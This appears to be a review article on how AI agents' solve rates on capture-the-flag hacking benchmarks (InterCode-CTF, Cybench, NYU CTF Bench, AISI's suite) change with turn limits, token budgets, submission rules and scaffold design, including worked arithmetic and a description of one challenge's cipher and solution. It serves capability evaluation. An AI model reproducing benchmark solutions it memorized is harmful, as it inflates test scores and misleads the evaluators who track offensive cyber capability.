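# How capture-the-flag solve rates rise with AI agents' turn limits and token budgets

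## What a capture-the-flag run is and what ends it

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle that the player wins by finding the flag, a short string of text hidden in a program, a website or an encrypted file. Universities, companies and hobby groups run CTF competitions, and teachers use the puzzles to train people in security. Since 2023, researchers have also given them to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer. CTFs are well suited to testing agents because a program can instantly check whether a flag is correct. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) use the results to track how good new models are at hacking.

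A run is one continuous attempt by an agent at one challenge. The usual measure is the solve rate, which is the share of runs that end with the correct flag, averaged over the challenges. An agent could go on typing commands for days at the tester's expense, so testers cap its turns, the amount of text it may process, its time or its spending. The cap affects the solve rate, because an agent that would have found the flag with its sixtieth command scores zero if the test stops at fifty. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 have tried to find out how much the solve rate rises when testers raise the cap, and whether it ever stops rising.

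### A simple challenge

Dynastic is one of the easier CTF challenges that researchers give to agents. The player receives a short Python program and a message it encrypted, which contains the flag. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) print the code in *Capture the Flags*. The program moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero and returning to A after Z, so HELLO becomes HFNOS. Spaces and punctuation stay the same but still count as positions. To recover the flag, the player moves each letter back by its position.

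Harder challenges put the flag behind a faulty website or inside a compiled program whose source code the player never sees. In either case, the player first has to find the weakness.

### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, the scaffold, turns the text into actions: it sends the model the task, runs the commands that the model writes, keeps the history and enforces the limits. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write one turn of this loop as three steps:

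- Act: $r_t, a_t = \text{Act}(m_t)$. The model reads the memory $m_t$ and writes a response $r_t$, which contains a command $a_t$.
- Execute: $s_t, o_t = \text{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$. The scaffold runs the command, which changes the state of the computer from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ and yields some output $o_t$.
- Update: $m_{t+1} = \text{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$. The scaffold adds the response and the output to the memory, and the next turn begins.

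A run on Dynastic might go like this. The prompt states the goal and lists the files. On the first turn the model reasons that it should look at the files and writes a command to print them. The scaffold runs the command in a sealed-off environment and adds the result to the memory. On the second turn the model works out the cipher and writes a script to reverse it, but the script doesn't count punctuation marks as positions, so the output is readable only up to the first one. On the third turn the model notices the error, fixes the count and gets the flag. On the fourth turn it submits the flag, and a checker compares it with the answer. With a limit of two turns, this run would have counted as a failure, even though the model had already worked out the cipher.

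Scaffolds differ in how much of the history they keep. The Cybench agent sees only the original prompt and its last three responses and outputs. The agents built for web challenges in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) keep the full history and summarize it when it gets too long. Scoring rules also differ. Zhang and colleagues count a run as solved if the flag appears in a command's output, whether or not the agent submits it.

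Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use two nested loops to separate the length of a run from the number of runs. The inner loop continues until the agent finds the flag or reaches *N* turns. The outer loop then wipes the agent's memory and starts a new run, up to *k* times. Raising *k* adds attempts that start from nothing, so only raising *N* gives the agent more turns to build on what it has already learned about the challenge.

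### Chat models and reasoning models

What a model does within a turn depends on how its developer trained it. A chat model has not been trained to reason at length before it answers, though it may write a line or two about its plan before it gives the command. Developers train a reasoning model to reason at length before it answers or acts, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates the arrival of reasoning models to late 2024. Of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested on Cybench, only OpenAI's o1-preview was a reasoning model.

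Reasoning models complicate any comparison at a fixed cap, because a single turn can contain thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call in tests outside cybersecurity. A turn limit lets a reasoning model think at length before each command, whereas under a token budget the same thinking leaves fewer tokens for later commands. The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models has also become less sharp, since several recent models let the tester turn reasoning up or down. Honarvar and colleagues ran four models both ways.

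### What ends a run

A run can end in seven ways:

- The agent submits the correct flag, and the run counts as solved.
- The agent submits too many wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues allow three submissions, which is the default for two of the public test sets.
- The agent reaches the turn limit.
- The agent uses up its total token budget. This covers everything the model reads and writes, including the history that it re-reads on every turn.
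- The time or the money runs out. Such caps are common in tests of programming ability: McFadyen and colleagues list time limits between ten minutes and 3.3 hours for one benchmark and a cap of $2 in the original paper for another.
- The context window fills up. This is the amount of text that a model can take in at one call, and a run cannot continue past it unless the scaffold drops old turns or replaces them with a summary (compaction).
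- The agent gives up. Bouchari and colleagues tell their agents to print a set phrase if they believe that the challenge is unsolvable. Wei and colleagues went the other way and removed the give-up tool from their scaffold, so that the agent would keep working.

A slow command does not necessarily end the run. In McFadyen and colleagues' programming and mathematics tests, the scaffold stops any command after three minutes and returns an error, and the agent can then continue.

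### The test sets

Four collections of challenges supply most of the evidence on longer runs.

InterCode-CTF is the easiest of these benchmarks. *InterCode* (2023) introduced it with 100 tasks from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice platform. Each task has an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. Wei and colleagues excluded ten tasks as unsolvable, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) also left some out.

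NYU CTF Bench has a test set of 200 challenges from the yearly competition at New York University's Cybersecurity Awareness Week. Zhang and colleagues class it as university level.

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Each is listed with the fastest human team's solve time, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When Zhang and colleagues published the set, no model could solve a challenge unaided that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

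AISI's own suite is private. It tests skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* sorts the tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. McFadyen and colleagues use 71 tasks, while AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports 78. The longest would take a human expert about 12 hours. AISI timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, so the human times are rougher than Cybench's.

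### How far the caps differ

Evaluations published in 2026 set very different limits. At the low end, Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, gave each model five turns per question. AISI and the security firm Irregular tested recent models with far higher limits than usual, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the result.

| Evaluation | Cap on one run | Challenges |
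|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches, October 2026 | 5 turns per subtask, plus 200,000 input and 32,000 output tokens | Cybench, split into 171 subtasks |
| Bouchari and colleagues, May 2026 | 50 turns | 30 web challenges from the XBOW benchmark |
| Irregular, with AISI, March 2026 | 1,000 turns | Part of Irregular's private tasks |
| Honarvar and colleagues, February 2026 | 200,000 tokens and 3 submissions | 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF, with altered versions of each |
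| AISI, standard setting | 2.5 million tokens | AISI's private suite |
| AISI, March 2026 | 50 million tokens | Part of AISI's private suite |

The largest turn limit in the table is 200 times the smallest, and the largest total token budget is 250 times the smallest. The five-turn cap is a little less severe than it seems because Mayoral-Vilches applies it to each subtask. A Cybench challenge has about four subtasks on average, so an agent can spend some 21 turns on a whole challenge. The agent also learns the right answer to each subtask before it starts the next. Even so, the cap keeps a strong model from doing most of what it can do. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of the subtasks under this cap. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the strongest models solve more than 80% of the 33 whole Cybench challenges he had used before when they get three attempts with hundreds of interactions in each.

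The number of tokens per turn also isn't fixed. Testers commonly allow between 50 and 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that this range corresponds to about 473,000 to 16 million tokens, which is a more than thirtyfold increase in tokens for a fivefold increase in turns.

Many published scores are reported without the turn limit or token budget used. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 sources for benchmarks in programming, mathematics and other fields, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no turn limit. AISI has asked evaluators to state such limits in cyber tests too, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a tight limit.

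### Which failures count against the model

A run scores zero unless the agent submits a correct flag. If the agent gives up or uses its three submissions on wrong flags, it stops with budget left, so a higher turn limit would not have helped. In other failed runs, the agent reaches a cap on turns, tokens, time or money before it finishes.

AISI's suite contains six tasks that should take a human expert eight hours or more. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt as well, so its failures on that task under the cap were due only to the budget. *More compute, more capability* adds that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a human would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

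Not every run that reaches its turn limit was close to succeeding. In Bouchari and colleagues' experiments, successful runs took about 11 turns on average, against a limit of 50. In its failed runs, their simplest agent tended to try one plausible but irrelevant idea after another, and more turns would probably have led to more of the same. The average is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because it excludes any run that would have succeeded after turn 50.

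Failures can also have several causes at once, as Mayoral-Vilches found in the transcripts of one open model, Kolibri-1. Of 171 subtasks, 117 ended with no answer after five turns. The cap may have been too tight, but the model also repeated itself, with 22% of its commands matching the previous one word for word. Wei and colleagues describe the same repetition in their agents and note that a higher turn limit does little to reduce it. The model also gave 50 wrong answers, 41 of them because the scaffold mistook the word "answer:" in the model's running commentary for a submission. When Mayoral-Vilches changed the rule for reading answers, the score rose from 4 subtasks to 9.

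A cap can decide which challenges enter a study. Honarvar and colleagues wanted challenges that strong models could already solve, so they tried four models on the 18 Cybench challenges with a Python solution, at 200,000 tokens per run. Only two challenges passed. This was a sensible filter for testing whether disguising the code of a solvable challenge would confuse the models. The models almost never solved the other 16 at that budget, but while some may have been too hard, others may only have needed a longer run.

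Recording how each run ended is the best way to tell these cases apart, but few evaluations publish this information. McFadyen and colleagues publish it for their five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line much as they do in a CTF, 39% of the failed runs had exhausted a budget of 10 million tokens, even though the scaffold told the agent whether each submission was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 1% of the failed runs had exhausted the budget of 30 million tokens, and in nearly all the others the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues don't report how failed runs ended on AISI's CTF tasks.

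## How solve rates are plotted against turns and tokens

A solve-rate curve shows the share of runs that have found the flag by each point in the budget. Testers measure the budget in turns, tokens or dollars and usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, so each step to the right multiplies the budget by the same factor. The unit affects the shape of the curve, because a turn late in a run uses many more tokens than an early one.

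### From turns to tokens

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so most scaffolds send it the whole history again on every turn. Suppose that each turn adds $m$ tokens to the history, counting both the model's response and the output of its command. The model then reads about $m$ tokens on turn 1, $2m$ on turn 2 and $nm$ on turn $n$. The input for a run of $n$ turns comes to

$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

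If $m$ = 2,000, 30 turns use 0.93 million input tokens and 100 turns use 10.1 million, so a little over three times the turns uses about eleven times the tokens. AISI's standard budget of 2.5 million tokens would run out during the fiftieth turn. A single long output also adds to the input on every later turn. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, an 8,000-token output adds 64,000 input tokens over the next eight turns.

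The formula roughly fits real runs. Between 50 and 250 turns it predicts a 25-fold rise in tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated a 34-fold rise over that range on SWE-Bench Pro. The formula keeps $m$ fixed, but later turns in those runs probably added more text than early ones.

This growth stops when the context window fills up. The smallest window among the models in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment was 200,000 tokens, which the example run would fill in 100 turns. Their scaffold compacts the history into a summary earlier, once it passes 130,000 tokens, or after about 65 turns in the example. If the summary is short, the history drops to almost nothing and starts to grow again, so over many cycles it averages about 65,000 tokens. A run's total token use then rises in proportion to its turns, and a budget of 50 million tokens allows about 770 turns. With an unlimited window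 and no compaction, the same budget would allow only 223.

A scaffold can also keep the history short from the start, as the Cybench agent's scaffold does. If the prompt and each of the three exchanges it keeps are 2,000 tokens long, no turn uses more than 8,000 tokens, and 100 turns use about 0.8 million. However, the agent can no longer see what it tried four turns ago.

### What testers count

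When every token counts towards the budget, as in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, re-reading earlier text uses most of the budget. In the 100-turn example, only 200,000 tokens, about 2% of the total, are new text.

Other ways of counting tokens give very different numbers. According to AISI's *setting limits*, a documentation page for its testing framework Inspect, the framework counts all tokens by default but can also count only output, including reasoning, or a weighted mix. In the example, a limit of 1 million tokens allows 31 turns if it covers all tokens and at least 500 if it covers only output. A published token limit is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states what it covers. McFadyen and colleagues plot the usual budgets for two question-answering benchmarks on an axis of total tokens, although the published limits are for output tokens. This matters little when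 a model answers a short question in one go, but it would be a serious error for a CTF run, where most of the total is re-read history.

Prompt caching lowers the price of this re-reading. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cached token costs a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. At a tenth of the price, the input for the 100-turn run costs about as much as 1.2 million uncached tokens. Caching doesn't change the token count, which is still 10.1 million. Anthropic tells its customers to add cached and uncached tokens together to get a call's total input.

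Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, argue that counting cached tokens doesn't change the shape of a curve plotted against tokens on a logarithmic axis. They studied coding agents on open-ended optimization problems, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The context window limits how much a model can re-read on each turn, so the count with cached tokens ends up as a constant multiple of the count without them, which only shifts the curve sideways.

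The argument holds only once the history has stopped growing. By turn 10 of the example run, the agent has used 20,000 new tokens and 110,000 in total. By turn 65 it has used 130,000 new tokens and 4.29 million in total, a 6.5-fold increase in new tokens and a 39-fold increase in the total. This difference matters little in a session of 100 million tokens, but agents solve many CTF challenges within the first few dozen turns, where the choice of count stretches or compresses the curve.

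### Turn axes and token axes

If an agent's solve rate rises by 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in total tokens, its curve is a straight line on a logarithmic token axis. While the history is still growing, total tokens rise with the square of the number of turns, so ten times the turns uses about a hundred times the tokens and adds 40 points. Once compaction keeps the history at a steady average length, ten times the turns uses only ten times the tokens and adds 20 points. On a logarithmic turn axis, the curve therefore bends at around turn 65 and continues at half its earlier slope. This bend comes only from the change in how the scaffold handles the history, though it could easily be mistaken for the agent running out of ideas.

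Models also differ in how much they do per turn. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) plots the same Cybench runs against dollars, tokens and tool calls, which are roughly the same as turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged about 21 tool calls per run, and the open model DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged about 145. When plotted against tool calls, most models' solve rates stop rising after about 50 calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash keeps finding flags past 800. Its calls are cheap, so its average run cost $0.42, against $0.36 for GPT-5.5, even though the tool-call plot makes it look far less efficient.

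In their joint tests, AISI plotted its results against tokens and Irregular against turns. Both axes are logarithmic, but a slope per tenfold increase in turns can't be compared with a slope per tenfold increase in tokens unless the reader also knows how the agent's history grew with each turn.

### Building the curve

McFadyen and colleagues build their curves one run at a time. For run $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the agent ever submits the correct flag and 0 if it never does. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens that the run had used when the agent first submitted it. The curve for that run is

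$$S_i(t) = s_i \cdot \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The curve for one run is thus a single step from 0 to 1 at the moment of success, or a flat line at 0 if the run fails. The solve-rate curve is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t).$$

Here are five invented runs with a cap of 50 million tokens:

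| Run | Correct flag at | 1 million | 5 million | 20 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 million | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 12 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 30 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Solve rate** | | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

The curve rises in visible steps when there are only five runs, but looks smooth when there are hundreds. It never falls, because a run that has found the flag stays solved. All failures count the same, so run E adds nothing to the curve whether the agent gave up after 2 million tokens or was still working at 50 million.

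### The slope at the cap

If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final solve rate is only a lower bound on what the agent could do with more, as AISI points out. To measure how fast it is rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the solve rate $y$ at the cap with the solve rate at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}(2)}.$$

Dividing by 0.301 converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase, since a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. In the invented example, the solve rate is 60% at 25 million tokens and 80% at 50 million, so the slope is 20 / 0.301, or about 66 percentage points per tenfold increase. Five runs are far too few for this measure, because the slope would be zero if run D had found its flag at 24 million tokens instead of 30 million.

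McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having reached a plateau if its slope at the cap is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. They call this a descriptive convention, and it works reasonably well for identifying curves that are almost flat. It is a very lax test for continued growth, because a model just above the threshold would gain only about one point if its budget rose from 50 million tokens to 500 million.

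The small number of runs further weakens the test. AISI's CTF data contain 71 challenges with five runs each, or 355 runs per model. One flag found between 25 and 50 million tokens adds 0.28 percentage points to the solve rate, which gives a slope of 0.94, just under the threshold. Two such flags give a slope of 1.87, so a model counts as still improving if two of its 355 runs succeed in the second half of the budget, even if both are at the same challenge. All ten models in the CTF data passed, so none of their curves ends completely flat, but some could be nearly flat. AISI warned that the curves and plateaus in its March 2026 results could shift with larger samples.

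A better test would compare the slope at the cap with the slope earlier in the same curve. McFadyen and colleagues calculate an average slope, starting from the budget at which the solve rate first exceeds 5%, but they use it to compare older models with newer ones. A curve whose slope fell from 30 points per tenfold increase in budget to 2 would still pass their test for continued growth.

### Retrospective caps and fresh runs

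Testers plot these curves from finished runs. To find the solve rate at 5 million tokens, they take the runs capped at 50 million and count only the flags found within the first 5 million tokens, rather than running the agent again with a lower cap. AISI calls success rates of this kind "token-censored" and bases its time-horizon estimates for different budgets on them.

A retrospective cap gives the solve rate at every smaller budget from one set of runs. This saves only a modest number of tokens, since separate runs at 50 million tokens, 25 million, 12.5 million and so on would together use less than twice as many as the runs at 50 million alone. The greater advantage is that the same runs are used for every budget, so a difference between two budgets can't come from chance differences between batches of runs.

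Kassianik and colleagues used this method on 39 Cybench challenges, with three runs at each. They capped most models at $2.10 per run, then counted every run that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate rose from 55.6% under the lower cap to 74.4% with full runs, a gain of 18.8 points (95% interval: 10.3 to 29.1). DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3 points. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 because it had solved most of its challenges for less than $0.80.

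DeepSeek v4 Pro gained nothing. Its original cap was $0.75, so the retrospective cap of $0.80 couldn't remove any of its successes. A retrospective cap can only show what happens below the original one, so this result doesn't show whether a longer run would help.

The method also assumes that an agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap. This is reasonable if the agent doesn't know its limit. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents the cost or token budget, so the first $0.80 of a long run should look like a run capped at $0.80, apart from chance. An agent that knows its limit may pace itself. With 2.5 million tokens, it might try the most likely weakness first and skip a slow search, while with 50 million it might begin by mapping the whole program. Cutting the long run off at 2.5 million tokens would then understate what the agent could do with that budget, and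 the curve would look steeper than it should.

A retrospective curve also can't show that a larger budget does harm, because the curve can't fall. Liu and colleagues had the same problem in their data, since a session's best score so far can never get worse. When they estimated how fast each agent improved, they therefore excluded all comparisons between two points in the same session.

Fresh runs at each budget avoid these problems, but they are noisy. Kassianik and colleagues made one such comparison on a defensive benchmark in which agents investigate security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, with a 95% interval for the change of −4.9 to +6.9 points. The runs with the higher cap cost less in total, so factors other than the cap evidently varied between the two batches. A separate limit of 250 messages ended 14 of the 93 runs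 at the higher cap. The comparison doesn't show whether agents pace themselves on CTFs, because the tasks were of a different kind and the agents didn't know their budget.

### Submission rules

The curve counts a run as solved if any of its submissions is correct, so the number of submissions allowed can affect the solve rate. Kassianik and colleagues allow three. In AISI's CTF runs, the scaffold told the agent whether it had succeeded but gave no hints about partial progress.

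If the agent in run C of the invented example had submitted three wrong flags before finding the right one at 12 million tokens, a limit of three submissions would have ended the run as a failure and lowered the final solve rate from 80% to 60%. Feedback on wrong flags helps because an agent that mistakes a decoy for the flag may otherwise stop working instead of spending the rest of its budget looking for the real one. Submission limits and feedback probably matter most at the right-hand end of the curve, because an agent in a long run has had more chances to submit a wrong flag. A tight submission limit could therefore look like a plateau.

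McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from further submissions on their five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, allowing up to 999 submissions per run. Averaged over runs with and without feedback, the gain from the first submission to the best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

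On Terminal-Bench, which is closer to a CTF, the gain was 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded, but agents reached 90% of the gain by the fifth submission with feedback, compared with the fourteenth without.

Even without feedback, the scoring is lenient, because a run counts as solved if any submission was right, although the agent couldn't know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They couldn't repeat the comparison for CTFs, because all of AISI's runs had given feedback. The effect may be smaller on CTFs, because a flag is usually too long to guess and an agent that has found one can often recognize it by its format.

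## Raising turn limits with the agents of 2024 and early 2025

Most evaluations of CTF agents in 2024 and early 2025 used a single low turn limit and varied other things, such as the model or the tools. On InterCode-CTF, the best published solve rate rose from 40% in 2023 to 95% in December 2024. The turn limit rose from 10 to 30 over the same period, but most of the gain came from better prompts, better tools and repeated attempts.

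### The first limits

The original InterCode-CTF agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4, had up to ten turns per task and solved 40 of the 100 tasks. These are short puzzles that took the people who built the benchmark an average of 3.5 minutes each, according to Zhang and colleagues. *InterCode* justifies testing over several turns by arguing that neither people nor agents can usually solve a CTF challenge on the first try. But ten turns left little room for trial and error, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) notes that GPT-4 struggled with tasks that needed several steps of investigation. GPT-4 solved 20 of the 33 general-skills tasks, but only 7 of 27 in reverse engineering and 4 of 19 in cryptography.

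Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, made five attempts at each of their 200 challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Each model had 48 hours, as in the original competitions. The results by category work out to 10 solved challenges for GPT-4 and 8 each for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. Two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA, solved none. Shao and colleagues also recorded why the attempts failed:

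| Model | Gave up | Reached the turn limit | Filled the context window | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 18% | 25% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 25% | 5% | 32% |
| Claude 3 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 4% |

All three models failed most often by giving up. More turns could have changed the outcome only for attempts that reached the turn limit, and probably for far fewer than all of those, because the models solved just 4% or 5% of the challenges even with five attempts at each.

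On Cybench, Zhang and colleagues allowed agents 15 turns for a whole challenge and limited most models to 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per call. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the challenges in one attempt, and GPT-4o solved 12.5%. With three attempts, GPT-4o's rate rose to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not change. Changes to the scaffold had mixed effects. With a terminal that kept its state between commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more challenge over three attempts, and GPT-4o solved three fewer.

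Zhang and colleagues raised the turn limit only as a side effect of their subtask mode, in which the agent answers a series of leading questions. It gets five turns for each question, or about 21 per challenge instead of 15. GPT-4o's rate of finding the final flag rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15.0%, and o1-preview's stayed at 10.0%. The extra turns and the hints together made little difference. This is only weak evidence that longer runs don't help, because the agent couldn't carry unused turns from an easy question over to a hard one.

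### Spending caps

In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues published EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools and a second model that summarizes long command outputs. It solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that EnIGMA was limited to $3 per challenge. A spending limit gives a cheap model more turns than an expensive one, so Zhuo and colleagues replaced it with a limit of 40 turns in their own version of the agent.

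Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*, compared EnIGMA with the older NYU agent, which they reran with newer models:

| Agent and model | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| NYU agent, GPT-4 Turbo | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| NYU agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| EnIGMA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| D-CIPHER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 22.5% |

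On NYU CTF Bench, changing the model added 7 percentage points to the older agent's score, while EnIGMA's design added half a point with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The spending cap doesn't seem to have limited EnIGMA much on this benchmark, since its solved challenges cost $0.35 on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 12% of the cap. If a slightly higher cap would have let it solve many more challenges, more of the solved runs should have cost close to the cap. On Cybench the average was $0.91, so the cap may have mattered more.

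Udeshi and colleagues' D-CIPHER also has a budget of $3, but it divides the work between a planner and executors. The planner breaks the challenge into tasks and hands each one to a new executor, which starts with an empty history and reports back with a summary. The planner has up to 30 turns and each executor up to 100. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes D-CIPHER's 5.5-point lead over EnIGMA on NYU CTF Bench to this division of labor. Udeshi and colleagues' test partly supports this, since the solve rate fell from 19.0% to 14.0% without the planner. However, removing the planner also reduced the available turns. A single executor has 100 turns, while a planner that delegates on each of its 30 turns could use up to 3,000 executor turns if the budget allowed.

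Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs most often ended at the spending cap, while most of the other models usually gave up before reaching it. Few runs reached the planner's turn limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore the only model in this group that a larger budget had an obvious chance of helping.

Udeshi and colleagues also found that solved runs took fewer turns than failed ones. They suggest that the agents may solve only the easy challenges, or that they may succeed only when they find the right path early and otherwise explore aimlessly until they stop. Part of the difference is automatic, because a run ends when the agent finds the flag, while a failed run continues until it reaches a limit or the agent gives up. Only longer runs on the same challenges could show whether the failed runs needed more turns.

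Training can raise solve rates a good deal at a fixed turn limit. Zhuo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B on simulated CTF runs generated from published solutions. With a limit of 40 turns both before and after training, the model's solve rate rose from 65.9% to 82.4% on InterCode-CTF, from 4.7% to 13.5% on NYU CTF Bench and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench.

### Ten turns against thirty

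*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, published by Palisade Research in December 2024, directly compared two turn limits. Palisade first ran an agent close to the original InterCode design on 85 tasks, with ten turns per attempt. The agent could see only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each output. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in one attempt and 53 in ten attempts, while GPT-4o solved 26 in one and 43 in ten.

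They then made several changes at once. They showed the agent its full history, installed more security tools and had the model return commands and flags in a fixed format. They also raised the turn limit to 12, because agents often found a flag on their last turn and had none left to submit it. The largest gain came from ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes down a thought before each command. With ReAct and ten turns, GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks. The earlier agent solved 50% in ten attempts of ten turns each, so the turn limit can't explain the gain.

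Their best agent had 30 turns and a planning step in which o1-preview wrote a plan for GPT-4o. It solved 81 of the 85 tasks in five attempts. To see which features mattered, the researchers changed one at a time:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No additional software packages | 78 |
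| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command format | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

With a limit of 10 turns instead of 30, the agent solved four fewer tasks, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. Even this may overstate the effect of the turn limit. The agent makes its plan just before turn 12, so unless the researchers moved the planning step forward for this test, a 10-turn run ended before the agent had a plan. The fairer comparison would then be with the agent that had 30 turns and no plan, which solved 78 tasks, a difference of one task.

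The effect is likely to be larger elsewhere, for two reasons. First, with five attempts per task, an agent that runs out of turns once has four more chances to find a quicker route, which hides some of the benefit of a longer run. Second, the tasks were easy for this agent, which often solved them in one or two turns. Only four tasks remained unsolved at 30 turns, so the score had almost no room to rise.

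Some of these early successes may also have come from memory. When Palisade's researchers told an agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, it got nine right within 12 turns, including seven in the first two turns. The researchers took the seven early flags as a sign that those tasks were simple, but also suspected that some of the benchmark had been in the models' training data.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) later reported stronger signs of the same problem on NYU CTF Bench. EnIGMA and D-CIPHER solved 14.4% of the benchmark's challenges but only 6.3% of the new challenges in five live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, but D-CIPHER's successes also fell from 49 of 360 to 35 when it was told not to use prior knowledge of a challenge, with the same tools and budget. An agent that has memorized a solution needs few turns to reach the flag, so memorization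 would raise solve rates at low turn limits and reduce the gain from raising those limits.

### From 10 to 80 turns with one model

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of the turn limit more carefully in May 2025. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open chat model with 32 billion parameters, in the NYU scaffold. They tested it on NYU CTF Bench, Cybench and 36 InterCode-CTF tasks. They sorted the 90 solvable InterCode-CTF tasks by how often the agent succeeded and picked the 36 from every level of difficulty. By default, they ran the agent 12 times on each challenge, with a limit of 20 turns per run.

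In the main experiment, Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 30 turns. The solve rate rose significantly on the three benchmarks, but the gains shrank as the limit grew. On InterCode-CTF, the agent solved an average of 58% of the tasks at 20 turns. They show the other results only in a graph.

Shrinking gains may sound like evidence against a log-linear curve, but a log-linear curve would produce them too. Suppose that the solve rate rises by 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in turns. Then the step from 10 to 20 turns adds

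$$20 \times \log_{10}(20/10) \approx 6.0$$

points, and the step from 20 to 30 adds

$$20 \times \log_{10}(30/20) \approx 3.5.$$

The second step adds as many turns as the first but multiplies the budget by a smaller factor. Testers have to compare equal multiples, such as successive doublings, to tell a log-linear curve from one that is flattening. The range from 10 to 30 turns contains only about one and a half doublings, so the two curves are hard to tell apart.

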